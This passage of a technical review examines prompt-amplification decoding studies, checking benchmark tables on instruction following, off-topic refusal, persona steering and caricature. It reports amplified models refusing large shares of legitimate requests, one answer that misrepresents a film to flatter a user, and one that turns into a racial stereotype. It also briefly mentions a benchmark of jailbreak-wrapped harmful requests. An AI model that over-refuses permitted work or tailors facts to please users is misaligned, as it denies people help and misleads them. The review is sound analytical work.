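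| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 98.9 / 72.5 / 43.9 | 17.9 / 60.6 / 80.7 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.87 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 80.3 / 66.0 / 61.0 | 50.3 / 75.5 / 77.2 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.91 |

Mu and colleagues built System-IFEval from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check every instruction. The strict score is based on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each prompt into constraints, which they put in the system prompt, and a question, which they put in the user's message.

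At α = 1, all five models improved, by 1.1 to 8.5 points. The average gain is 3.1 points, or 1.7 without Llama, although a heading in the paper gives 5.2. The two models with the lowest starting scores gained least, but Dong and colleagues write that models with lower starting scores benefited most. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. Llama still did better, but lost almost half of its gain.

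Llama's gain of 8.5 points is probably real, since it matches what Mu and colleagues found for this model at α = 1 on their own version of the test. Dong and colleagues found almost no difference between the original prompts and their split ones, and conclude that the gains come from amplification alone. But Mu and colleagues found that merely putting constraints in the system prompt lowers Llama's score by 11 points. Amplification may be making up for part of that loss, so Llama's gain may be unusual.

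### Rewording the prompt

A better-worded prompt might make amplification unnecessary. Dong and colleagues tested this by writing the IFEval system prompts in five ways, including as a numbered list and with key words in capitals. The test apparently covers only Qwen-2.5-7B, since the results match that model's results in their main experiment.

| Version | Strict accuracy, α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
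| V0 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| V1 | 57.0 | 68.6 |
| V2 | 57.7 | 65.7 |
| V3 | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| V4 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

Amplification helped with every version and narrowed the gap between the best and the worst from about seven points to under four, so the choice of wording mattered less. The gains varied far more than Dong and colleagues report. They describe a range of 5.4 to 7.2 points, but the gains calculated from the scores range from 1.2 to 11.6.

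The main experiment used V0, which was the best wording without amplification and the worst with it. A developer who started with V1 could gain about seven points by switching to V0, or nearly twelve by amplifying V1. The best amplified version beat the best unamplified one by almost five points, so amplification produced a gain that these rewordings alone did not, at least for one model.

### Refusing what is off topic

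OffTopicEval tests whether a model stays within the role its system prompt assigns, such as a medical assistant, and declines all other requests. Dong and colleagues used 21 roles, with 50 legitimate and 50 off-topic requests for each. Without amplification, Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every legitimate request but refused only 18% of the off-topic ones. At α = 2, it refused 81% of the off-topic requests but also more than half of the legitimate ones.

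In Dong and colleagues' results, acceptance rates for legitimate requests fell by 14 to 55 points at α = 2 in all five models. This contradicts their statement that acceptance "remains stable or even increases" with more strength. The statement fits a different experiment in the same paper, which used an explicit negative prompt instead of the default one.

Suppose a medical assistant receives 900 legitimate requests and 100 off-topic ones. At Llama's rates, ordinary decoding would wrongly refuse about 10 of the legitimate requests and answer 82 of the off-topic ones. At α = 2, the assistant would answer only 19 off-topic requests, but it would wrongly refuse about 505 legitimate ones. At α = 1, it would answer 39 off-topic requests and wrongly refuse 247 legitimate ones, which is still too many for most developers.

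OffTopicEval's summary score hides this because it weights the two kinds of request equally. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate, which also covers disguised off-topic requests. Llama improved from 17.6 to 49.0 on this score, but it still refused only 30% of disguised requests at α = 2, up from 1%.

The false refusals follow from how the method works. A prompt that tells a model to refuse certain requests also makes it somewhat more likely to refuse others. Amplification boosts the words the prompt favours, whether or not the instruction applies to the request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prompt raises the chance that a reply to a legitimate question opens with an apology from 0.5% to 5%. Ordinary greedy decoding would still answer the question. Amplification raises the chance of an apology to about 36% at α = 1 and 85% at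 α = 2, where the model refuses.

### Personas and preferences

Prompt-Steering measures how far a system prompt moves a model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk. The prompt contains one or five statements typical of a certain kind of person. With one statement, every model's score rose at α = 1 and again at α = 2. With five statements, the scores were between 0.85 and 0.93 before amplification and rose by 0.02 to 0.06.

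Amplifying one statement gave only part of the benefit of using five, though Dong and colleagues conclude that amplification lets one statement have the effect of several. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one statement at α = 2 scored 0.73, while five statements without amplification scored 0.85. Across the five models, amplification closed between 44% and 80% of the gap between one unamplified statement and five. Adding four sentences to the prompt was therefore more effective than amplification, which doubles the computation.

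The exact figures are also in doubt. With one statement and no amplification, Qwen-2.5-7B scores 0.77 in the appendix's detailed breakdown but 0.60 in the main results. The breakdown also gives the amplified Llama model a score of 1.01, although the scale should end at 1.

In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim separately tested preferences of this kind, using system prompts that describe what a particular user values in an answer. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5. Amplifying the difference between the model's predictions under this prompt and under a neutral one raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score from 3.25 to 3.68. The best strength was α = 2, and the score was slightly lower at α = 3. Generation took 2.02 times as long per token.

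Most of this gain was possible without amplification. Marking the system prompt with asterisks, so that it stood out from the rest of the text, raised the average to 3.56 with no loss of speed. However, the asterisks lowered the same model's score on IFEval from 31.5% to 28.4%.

Kim, Kang and Kim's full method adds a small trained component that scores how well each possible token fits the system prompt. The component scored 3.43 alone and 3.95 when combined with the amplified shift. The two signals evidently carry different information. The shift reflects only how the prompt already affects the model's predictions, while the component was trained on 65,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The component also helped in the conversations where OPAD had failed. With both signals, the share of correct responses to repeated conflicts rose from 6.5% to 25.0%.

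### How much strength an instruction needs

Dong and colleagues propose using a larger α the more an instruction conflicts with a model's training to be a helpful assistant. They recommend 0.5 to 1 for formatting, and 1 to 2 for refusing help, playing an incompetent student or taking on a charged political persona.

The arithmetic of decoding gives the rule only partial support. Suppose w is the token that the instruction calls for and d is the one that the model would otherwise choose. Then w overtakes d when

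α > log[ p(d | context) / p(w | context) ] / [ shift(w) − shift(d) ]

The numerator is d's remaining lead with the instruction in place, and the denominator is how much the instruction has reduced that lead. For the enthusiastic reply with "Wow" and "Certainly", this gives 0.69/1.95, the strength of about 0.36 at which the first word changed.

When an instruction conflicts with the model's training, the lead it has to overcome is probably larger, but the instruction may also have moved the prediction further. If a prompt raises the odds of a refusal from 1:1,000 to 1:10, a strength of 0.5 is enough to change the top choice, even though refusing goes strongly against the model's training. A formatting instruction that raises the odds of a bullet point only from 1:4 to 1:2 needs a strength of 1, although nothing in the training opposes bullet points.

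The experiments also allow other explanations. On OffTopicEval, which should need strong amplification, Qwen-2.5-7B's summary score was highest with no amplification, and Llama's was slightly higher at α = 1 than at α = 2. On Prompt-Steering, Qwen-2.5-32B's score for political views with one statement fell from 0.70 at α = 1 to 0.57 at α = 2, while its scores in the other three categories rose.

The tests also differ in how much precision they demand. A response to an IFEval prompt may have to avoid commas for 300 words, so a single badly chosen token can make it fail. A response can contain many such tokens and still fit a persona, and a score that measures only how far an answer has moved doesn't fall when it moves too far. This would explain why GPT4All-J did best at α = 2 with prompts such as "write a rap response", which hardly conflict with being helpful. Kim, Kang and Kim also found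 α = 2 best for user preferences, though their method chose only among the ten most probable tokens, which excluded the improbable ones that make high strengths risky.

For exact instructions, much lower strengths may be enough. In Mu and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, α = 0.2 raised the score on System-IFEval from 66.6% to 75.3%, and no strength up to 1 raised it above 77.2%.

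## What should the prompt be contrasted with?

Amplification enlarges whatever differs between the two runs, so the reference context determines which effects of the prompt it strengthens. If the reference run has no prompt, amplification strengthens all of them, including unwanted side effects.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes "I am of low STEM proficiency" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). This user needs simple explanations, but mentioning STEM also makes every STEM-related word more likely. If the reference run contains "I am of high STEM proficiency" instead, both runs mention STEM, so the topic's effect cancels out and the difference in proficiency remains.

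In an invented example, this user asks for something to read about, and the answer can only be "history", "magnets" or "tensors".

| | history | magnets | tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| High proficiency | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Low proficiency (α = 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Low against no statement, α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Low against high, α = 1 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

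Amplifying the difference from a prompt with no statement makes tensors slightly more likely, even though they are an advanced topic, simply because the user mentioned STEM. Amplifying the difference from a prompt with the high-proficiency statement almost eliminates them.

The same α often has a stronger effect with a matched pair. For "magnets", the shift is 0.98 against no statement and 1.39 against the high-proficiency statement. A strength that works with one reference may therefore be too high with another. He et al. recommend matched pairs for estimating how strongly a text reflects a statement, but their formula for generating text uses the prompt without a statement as the reference.

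Here are the main choices for the same user statement:

| Reference context | Example | What should mostly cancel |
|---|---|---|
| None | (nothing) | The effect of the question and the answer so far |
| Default prompt | "You are a helpful assistant" | The general manner of an assistant |
| Scrambled or random | "proficiency am low STEM I of" | The effect of the individual words, if they are the same |
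| Opposite | "Assume the user is an expert" | Whatever the two texts happen to share |
| Matched pair | "I am of high STEM proficiency" | Everything except the level |

### Scrambled, random and opposite instructions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, compared four references on instruction-tuned models. The first three were no instruction, the original instruction with some words deleted and the rest shuffled, and a random word. The fourth replaced every task's instruction with the line "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked", followed by a remark that the model never gets it right.

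They subtracted ε times the reference logits from the logits with the instruction and picked the token with the highest result. Their usual ε of 0.3 is equivalent to an α of about 0.43. The table shows ROUGE-L scores averaged over 119 tasks that the models had not seen in training. Tk-Large, Tk-XL and Tk-XXL have 0.8, 3 and 11 billion parameters.

| Model | No amplification | Shuffled | None | Random word | Opposite |
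|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Large | 41.1 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Tk-XL | 45.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Tk-XXL | 46.0 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| OpenSNI-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.5 |

The opposite instruction was best for all four models, but only by a little. Using no instruction in the reference run gave about three quarters of the opposite instruction's average gain. Kim and colleagues call the opposite instruction consistently the best, but their further tests don't fully support this. On a second dataset, Tk-Large gained 1.3 points with no instruction as the reference and only 0.2 with the opposite one. Alpaca-7B, which was not trained on this collection of tasks, gained almost eight points on it, and the choice of reference changed that gain by less than half a point.

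Scores on some individual tasks also changed a lot, which the averages don't show. With the opposite instruction, OpenSNI-7B rose from 60.9 to 66.5 on questions about cause and effect but fell from 43.3 to 34.6 on word analogies.

Kim and colleagues also tested each noisy instruction by itself, without any contrast. The more an instruction lowered the scores when used alone, the more it raised them when used as the reference. They compare this to anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. On their account, the noisy instruction anchors the reference prediction to wrong answers, and subtracting that prediction makes those answers less likely.

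Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR*, a benchmark for contrastive methods in image models, that a contrast helps the right token against a wrong one only if the reference run favours the wrong token more strongly than the ordinary run does. A prompt that asks for wrong answers should do this more reliably than a random word, if the model understands the prompt. The wrong answers must also be ones the model is likely to give, since there is little to gain from penalising a mistake it would never make.

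Some of the gain may have come from removing a bias towards one label. On true-or-false tasks, Tk-XL often gave nearly every question the same answer, and the opposite instruction made its answers more balanced. That raises the score if the right answers are balanced too, even if the model is no better at telling true from false.

Chen and colleagues warn about this confusion, and in one comparison they use a disturbed instruction as the reference. They asked a model whether various objects were in a picture. The contrast lowered the share of "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% for absent objects, but also from 74.4% to 72.9% for present ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%.

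### Paired prompts for faithfulness, honesty and safety

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, write both prompts by hand: a positive prompt to encourage the desired behaviour, and a negative one to discourage it or elicit a competing behaviour. To make a model faithful to a document, they instruct it to answer from the supplied context in the positive prompt and from its own knowledge in the negative one. Context-aware decoding instead draws out the model's own knowledge by omitting the document.

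The method also has a plausibility constraint. The table covers three of the tests on four open models. The faithfulness figures are the percentages of answers that agree with a passage containing an altered fact. The middle figure comes from the better of two prompts that ask the model to follow the passage, without any contrast. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, and SafeEdit consists of harmful requests, many of them wrapped in text designed to get past a model's safeguards.

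| Model | Faithfulness: ordinary / best prompt / PromptCD | TruthfulQA: ordinary / PromptCD | SafeEdit attacks resisted: ordinary / PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 / 74.6 / 76.0 | 33.7 / 42.6 | 40.6 / 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9 / 74.4 / 72.7 | 32.0 / 49.2 | 12.2 / 95.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 / 73.4 / 86.2 | 48.6 / 50.8 | 9.9 / 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 / 82.6 / 90.4 | 46.9 / 55.0 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

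PromptCD raised average faithfulness by about 30 points, but a good prompt alone had already raised it by 25. The contrast did more to suppress answers from memory. At best, these made up an average of 18% of answers with a prompt alone and 8% with PromptCD.

Bi and colleagues report no honesty or safety results for the positive prompt alone, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the contrast. A safety instruction alone might have produced much of Llama 3's rise from 12% to 95%, with half the computation. All the SafeEdit requests were also harmful, so a model that refused everything would score very well, and false refusals are a known side effect of amplifying prompts that tell a model to refuse.

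Bi and colleagues tried strengths equivalent to α = 0.25, 1 and 4 on Llama 2, and the middle value gave the best average score for all three behaviours. In order of increasing strength, the averages were 77.3, 78.9 and 70.5 for faithfulness, 39.6, 46.8 and 44.9 for honesty, and 83.3, 90.0 and 85.3 for safety.

The plausibility constraint was essential. Bi and colleagues counted how many answers contained either the passage's answer or the one from memory. With ordinary decoding, 79% to 92% did, depending on the model, and PromptCD with the constraint stayed within two points of that. Without the constraint, the figures fell to between 31% and 62%, which means many answers contained neither.

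### Describing the unwanted behaviour

Dong and colleagues found false refusals when they used a default prompt as the reference, which suggests another use for a negative prompt. In a second experiment on OffTopicEval, their reference was a prompt describing an "overly helpful" assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. The table shows how the results, in per cent, changed between α = 0 and α = 3.

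| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 78.4 | 65.5 → 53.4 | 35.1 → 26.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 → 93.8 | 33.1 → 50.4 | 44.7 → 34.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 → 93.6 | 51.9 → 67.0 | 17.7 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 → 96.2 | 17.9 → 62.8 | 1.4 → 4.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 → 94.4 | 50.3 → 54.6 | 13.5 → 12.7 |

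The benefit is clearest for Llama. With the overly helpful prompt and α = 3, the medical assistant from the earlier example would refuse about 35 of its 900 legitimate requests and answer 37 of the 100 off-topic ones. With the default prompt and α = 1, it would refuse 247 and answer 39. The two settings have almost the same OffTopicEval summary score, 49.9 and 50.1, because that score also counts the disguised requests.

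This is probably because the custom prompt and the negative prompt both call for answering legitimate requests, so the shift gives refusals little extra weight. When a request is openly off-topic, only the custom prompt calls for a refusal, and amplification strengthens it. A default prompt gives no instructions about roles, so the shift contains any general tendency to refuse that the custom prompt creates.

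With the explicit negative prompt, four of the five models refused fewer disguised requests than without amplification, and Llama still refused fewer than one in twenty. These results contradict Dong and colleagues' own claim that the prompt helps particularly with disguised requests. If a disguise makes the model treat a request as part of its role, both prompts lead it to answer, so there is no refusal to amplify. The default reference raised the refusal rate for disguised requests in all five models, but it also made them refuse more legitimate requests.

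Qwen-2.5-7B became more likely to answer requests of every kind. Amplification can turn a refusal into an answer only if refusing was relatively more likely under the reference. So for this model, the "overly helpful" prompt must often have made refusals more likely than the custom prompt did. A developer can check for this by running the negative prompt alone before using it as a reference.

### Brief against verbose reasoning

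*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) applies a matched pair to the long chains of thought of reasoning models, which often find the right answer and then check it repeatedly. The pair contrasts a sentence telling the model to be concise and not to verify its results with one telling it to double-check every step and consider alternatives.

Unlike the methods above, DoubtLess takes the shift from a different model. The large model, Qwen3-32B, sees neither sentence. A much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the problem and the reasoning so far under each sentence, and the decoder adds the difference to the large model's logits:

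score(v) = z_large(v) + α · [ z_small(v | brief) − z_small(v | verbose) ]

Luo and Chen use α = 5. The decoder considers only tokens that are already plausible under the large model. It also keeps the large model's own logit for the marker that ends the reasoning, so the contrast works by making another round of checking less likely to begin, rather than by directly making that marker more likely.

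The table shows results for 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, each attempted three times. One of the comparisons, NoWait, bans words such as "wait" and "but". In the random-target control, the decoder computes the usual adjustments at every step but assigns them to the plausible tokens at random.

| Method | Length of reasoning | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the large model to be concise | −25% | −1.0 |
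| NoWait | −20% | −2.7 |
| DoubtLess | −31% | −0.9 |
| Random-target control | −1% | +0.8 |

The control disturbs the logits by the same amounts as DoubtLess, uses the same list of plausible tokens and treats the end marker in the same way. The reasoning length hardly changed under the control, so none of these can explain why DoubtLess shortens the reasoning. It must matter which tokens the small model raises and lowers. The control doesn't show that a verbose prompt is a better reference than a neutral one. Testing that would require contrasting the brief sentence with no extra sentence.

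The small model's predictions under the two prompts differ mostly where they should, after the right answer has first appeared. In correct solutions to AIME 2025 problems, the KL divergence between the predictions was about seven times as large after that point as before it. Words such as "But" and "Alternatively" became less likely after the answer but kept their probability earlier, while the model was still working on the problem. On one problem, ordinary decoding produced 2,369 more tokens after reaching the answer, compared with 523 for DoubtLess. NoWait bans the words on its list throughout the solution, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 14 points.

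For Qwen3-32B, asking for concise reasoning was almost as effective as using DoubtLess. DoubtLess had a larger advantage for two other model families, on a smaller set of problems. EXAONE-4.0 shortened its reasoning by 8% when asked and by 25% with DoubtLess. For Granite-4.2, the reductions were 14% and 40%.

Reversing the sign of α makes the reasoning longer, as expected if the contrast concerns checking. On AIME 2025, α = −5 lengthened the reasoning by 26%. Setting α = 10 shortened it by 36% but lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or seven fewer correct answers in 90 attempts. The right strength also depends on which model supplies the shift. At α = 5, replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy by 22 points. When Qwen3-32B supplied its own shift, α = 1 was enough to shorten the reasoning by 26% without lowering accuracy.

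Using a small model also avoids most of the extra computation. Its two runs add about 4% to the computation per token, and because the reasoning was shorter, the average problem took 119 seconds instead of 156.

### When a contrast cancels another instruction

A prompt often contains instructions whose effects the contrast is not meant to change. If these instructions are included in both runs, their effects cancel only if they are the same in each. Otherwise, amplification changes those effects too.

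*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in image models. The method it studies amplifies the difference between a model's predictions for a photograph and for a distorted copy, so that answers depend more on what is visible. Without an instruction to abstain when unsure, nine models using this method abstained in 3 of 21,816 answers about which dish a photograph showed. Adding the instruction for both the photograph and the distorted copy helped less than it should have. The instruction tends to have a larger effect with the distorted copy, because the model has more reason to be unsure, and the method subtracts that larger effect.

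Suppose the instruction raises the log odds of abstaining by 2 for the clear photograph and by 3 for the distorted one. (These numbers are invented.) Its effect on the final score then depends on where it appears:

| Runs with the instruction | Effect of the instruction | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 + α(2 − 3) | +1 | 0 |
| Clear photograph only | (1 + α) × 2 | +4 | +6 |
| Separate run (the repair) | 2 | +2 | +2 |

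A strength of 2 completely cancels the instruction if it is in both runs. If the instruction is only in the run with the clear photograph, amplification increases the effects of both the instruction and the photograph. In a test of the second setup, LLaVA-Mistral abstained on about three quarters of all questions, often without good reason.

The repair uses three runs:

score = log p(v | photo, instruction) + α · [ log p(v | photo) − log p(v | distorted photo) ]

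The shift now comes from two runs without the instruction, so α changes only the effect of the photograph. The instruction keeps its ordinary effect through the first run, which includes it. The plausibility constraint also has to use the first run, because when Zhang and colleagues applied it to the prediction without the instruction, it excluded the abstention token in every case they measured.

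The test of the repair used LLaVA-Mistral and 949 photographs of dishes that the model had failed to identify in ten attempts. With the instruction in both runs, the model kept only half as many of its justified abstentions as it did with the repair, and almost all the missing abstentions became wrong answers. Across the full set of 2,424 photographs, both versions identified the same number of dishes.

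The overall gain was smaller. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers and justified abstentions together for five models, using the same instruction throughout. The repair raised this total by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points in four models and lowered it by 1.4 in the fifth, compared with putting the instruction in both runs. The repair also preserves the effect of a bad instruction. MiniCPM-V2.6 did better without this instruction than with it, even with the repair.

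The same algebra applies to text. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to admit when a supplied document doesn't contain the answer, and a developer uses context-aware decoding with that prompt in both runs. The model has even more reason to say that it doesn't know in the reference run, which has no document, so the subtraction would probably make such admissions rarer. The developer could avoid this by measuring the document's effect in two runs without the instruction, but decoding would then need three runs in total. In the image tests, decoding with three runs took 1.41 times as long as with two.

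## Does strong amplification produce caricature?

Suppose a user again asks the model that plays a six-year-old for the melting point of iron, this time with amplification. The model might answer that it doesn't know but that iron must get really, really hot, which is closer compliance because a child could well say it. At a higher strength, the model might giggle, talk about its teddy bear and never mention iron, which would be a caricature of a child. At a still higher strength, the answer might become incoherent and break up into fragments of words. A score for how childlike an answer sounds would probably be higher for the caricature than for the compliant answer, so distinguishing these outcomes requires other measures.

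### A measurable definition

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) examined texts that GPT-4 wrote as a member of a group, such as conservatives or 80-year-olds. It defines a caricature as a text that individuates, meaning it shows the features that set the group apart, and also exaggerates those features at the expense of a meaningful response to the topic. Individuation alone isn't a fault, since groups do differ in their views on some topics.

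Their measure needs two kinds of comparison text. To test how GPT-4 writes a nonbinary person's forum post about computers, for example, they also generate posts about computers by "a person" and posts by a nonbinary person with no topic given. A classifier tries to tell the posts under test from those by "a person", and its accuracy is the score for individuation. For exaggeration, they take the words that best separate the two kinds of comparison text and use them to define an axis, in a numerical representation of meaning, that runs from the topic to the persona. If s is the average similarity of a set of posts to the persona end of this axis, then

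exaggeration = [ s(persona and topic) − s(topic only) ] / [ s(persona only) − s(topic only) ]

A score of 0 means the posts lean no further towards the persona than posts by "a person", and a score of 1 means they lean as far as posts with no topic.

In that example, GPT-4's nonbinary person wrote mainly about identity. Among the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones. GPT-4 wrote all these posts from ordinary prompts, so amplification may start from text that is already exaggerated.

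A test of amplification could compute the exaggeration score at each strength, using the axis from α = 0 throughout. The individuation score would help less, because amplification favours words that reveal the context, so the score should rise with both compliance and caricature. A rising exaggeration score would only be a warning, because the formula doesn't define how much the persona should affect an answer. An answer for a toddler should differ from one for an adult, but judging how much requires a target, such as texts by real members of the group. The test should also compare answers produced at the same strength with one another, since an average can hide a loss of variety.

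A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. Cheng and colleagues found low scores for GPT-4's simulated women, but one of these women was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner, which fits the stereotype that women enjoy housework.

### How amplification exaggerates

Suppose a model is about to explain Newton's second law, the context is "I am a toddler", and the answer can only begin with "Newton's", "When" or "Wowza".

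| | Newton's | When | Wowza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the context | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| With the context (α = 0) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Amplified, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

"When" could open a simple explanation, such as "When you push a toy car, it moves." It suits a toddler best and is already the model's most likely opening at α = 0. "Wowza" is less likely but is stronger evidence of the context, which makes it 7.5 times as likely, compared with about three times for "When". Raising α to 1 mostly removes "Newton's", the opening meant for an adult. Almost no unsuitable openings remain after that, so raising α further moves probability from "When" to "Wowza". Above an α of about 1.45, greedy decoding picks "Wowza".

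A plausibility constraint can prevent much of the incoherence at high strengths, but not this kind of exaggeration, because the words involved needn't be rare. With β = 0.1, the cut-off would be 5.5%, and "Wowza" has a probability of 15% before amplification. Amplification also reduces variety, and at α = 3 four out of five sampled answers would open with the same word.

Each chosen word is added to the text that both runs continue. After "Wowza", the reference run also takes on the childish tone, so the shift shrinks. Even if the shift fell to zero, the tone would probably remain, because the model would continue in the style of its own opening. An exaggerated start can therefore make a whole answer exaggerated without further amplification, but the exaggeration need not keep growing.

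The shift can shrink quickly in image models that generate one token at a time. Xu, Blaschko and Tiulpin (2025) found in *SoftCFG* that the difference between the runs with and without the label soon vanished as the sequence grew, even in images of only 16 by 16 tokens. The label is at the start of the sequence, and the model relies more and more on the tokens it has already generated.

### Newton's second law for a toddler

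He and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model the context "I am a toddler" and asked it to explain Newton's second law. They published an excerpt of its answer at each of five amplification strengths.

| Strength α | The answer |
|---|---|
| −3 | A formal definition of the "Law of Acceleration", which relates force to acceleration |
| −1 | The formula F = ma, with an example about two cars |
| 0 | An excited tone, a "super cool secret code" and a toy car that moves when you push it |
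| 1 | "WOWZA!", giggling, and the point that pushing harder with your feet makes you go faster |
| 3 | More giggling, "you little TODDLER", and a comparison of the law to running around and playing |

The answer at α = 1 still contains the physics, and pushing harder to go faster is arguably closer to the second law than the toy car at α = 0. At α = 3, the model repeats the user's description back to them, and the excerpt no longer connects force with motion. This fits the definition of a caricature because the answer has more of the persona and less of the topic. These excerpts are only an illustration, since there is one shortened answer per strength, from a small and old model.

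A more disturbing example compares "I am a white person interested in science" with the same sentence about a black person. Without amplification, both users got an ordinary explanation. At α = 3, the model asked the black user to imagine a police officer trying to stop them, calculated the force the officer would need, and advised respect for law enforcement. He et al. present this as a way to reveal a model's hidden bias. The example also shows that amplification can turn a faint stereotype into the main content of an answer.

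In the user study, fifteen people rated 70 answers to questions about films, such as "I like comedy movies, tell me about the movie Blade Runner 2049", at amplification strengths from −1 to 3. They used a scale from 1 (not personalised) to 5 (personalised). Ratings rose with amplification strength (rank correlation 0.67).

Raters judged how personalised the answers seemed, not how good they were, and under their instructions they didn't have to consider whether an answer was factually correct. At α = 1, the model's answer was that *Blade Runner 2049* is a mainly serious film, not a comedy. At α = 3, its answer was that the film has funny exchanges between androids and comic relief from a "campy" performance by Jared Leto. An answer that misrepresents the film to suit the user should score well on this scale. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, the ratings measure individuation but not exaggeration.

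He and colleagues checked for side effects in other experiments, but these offer only limited reassurance. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at α = 3. But the model only had to choose one of the listed answers, so the test could not show whether it would invent comic relief when writing freely. The contexts were also unlike a persona that calls for a different answer: "I am a middle school teacher", "Math is not real" and a long passage of fiction.

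The tests of coherence and diversity stopped at α = 1, so they don't cover the strengths at which the toddler's answer and the film description went wrong. The contexts in these tests specified a format, such as a news article or a poem. The coherence score measured how similar in meaning a text's continuation was to its start. It fell slightly for news articles, from 0.698 to 0.669, and hardly changed for encyclopedia entries. The diversity score measured how little a text repeated its own phrases, so a model could open every answer with "Wowza" and still score perfectly if no single answer repeated a phrase.

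One of their experiments does have a target to compare the output with. The model saw 24 of a person's past tweets and had to rephrase a sentence in that person's style, and the score was the overlap of single words with what the person had really written. The score was 0.42 at α = −0.5, 0.39 with ordinary prompting and 0.36 at α = 0.2, so giving the past tweets more influence made the result less like the person's writing. But leaving the tweets out altogether scored 0.40, slightly above ordinary prompting, so this isn't a clean test of exaggeration. He and colleagues think that 24 tweets contain a lot of irrelevant information, which amplification would strengthen along with the style.

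### Weak students and young writers

Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of persona whose output a program can score. In one test, the model answered school mathematics problems as a strong or a weak student. In the other, it wrote like someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, and the score was the average distance, in school grades, from the intended reading level. Each cell gives results for α = 0, 1 and 2, with the students' accuracy in per cent.

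| Model | Strong student | Weak student | Reading-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 | 88.0 / 46.5 / 30.0 | 2.80 / 2.23 / 2.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 | 91.0 / 31.5 / 11.0 | 3.36 / 2.09 / 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 | 94.5 / 44.5 / 21.5 | 2.74 / 2.39 / 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 | 43.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 1.66 / 1.46 / 1.39 |
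| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 10.5 | 3.13 / 2.70 / 2.55 |

Without amplification, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems when told to act as a weak student, almost as many as in the strong role, so it was clearly ignoring the instruction. At α = 2 it solved 11%. Dong and colleagues count this as success, but they have no figure for what a real weak student would score. They treat lower scores as better, so a model that answered every question with nonsense would rank best. Real weak students get many easy problems right and make recognisable mistakes on harder ones. A convincing test would compare the model with such students problem by problem.

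The strong student gives some idea of how much amplification itself harms accuracy, since an instruction to be good at mathematics shouldn't make a model worse at it. Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2, and all five models lost between 7.5 and 18 points. This is probably because the default assistant is good at mathematics too, so the correct steps mostly cancel in the shift, leaving largely the manner of a strong student. Some of the weak student's errors may come from the same damage rather than from the role. The damage can hardly explain a fall of 80 points, but it makes the 11% harder to interpret.

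Amplification wasn't always necessary. When prompted to act as a weak student, Olmo solved only 19% of the problems without amplification (α = 0), although Dong and colleagues write that standard prompting can't make models simulate weak students.

The reading-level test does have a target, so it can penalise overshooting. Suppose the target is grade 2, and a model writes at grade 5 without amplification, grade 3 at α = 1 and grade 0 at α = 2. The errors are 3, 1 and 2 grades, so α = 1 is the best of the three. A test that only rewarded simpler text would give α = 2 the best score.

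By this standard, amplification improved compliance in all five models. Qwen-2.5-14B's error shrank from 3.36 to 1.78 grades. Most of each model's improvement came by α = 1, and Qwen-2.5-32B's error then rose slightly, from 2.39 to 2.46. That increase is too small to prove that the model had begun to overshoot. The scores also don't show the direction of an error, so some texts may have become too simple while others were still too difficult. Signed errors for each age would show whether this happened.

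Dong and colleagues say that amplification cuts the overshoot by nearly half. On the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the scale used here, the reduction is that large only for Qwen-2.5-14B, and the others are between 10% and 25%. On the Gunning fog index, another readability formula, the reductions range from 39% to 61%.

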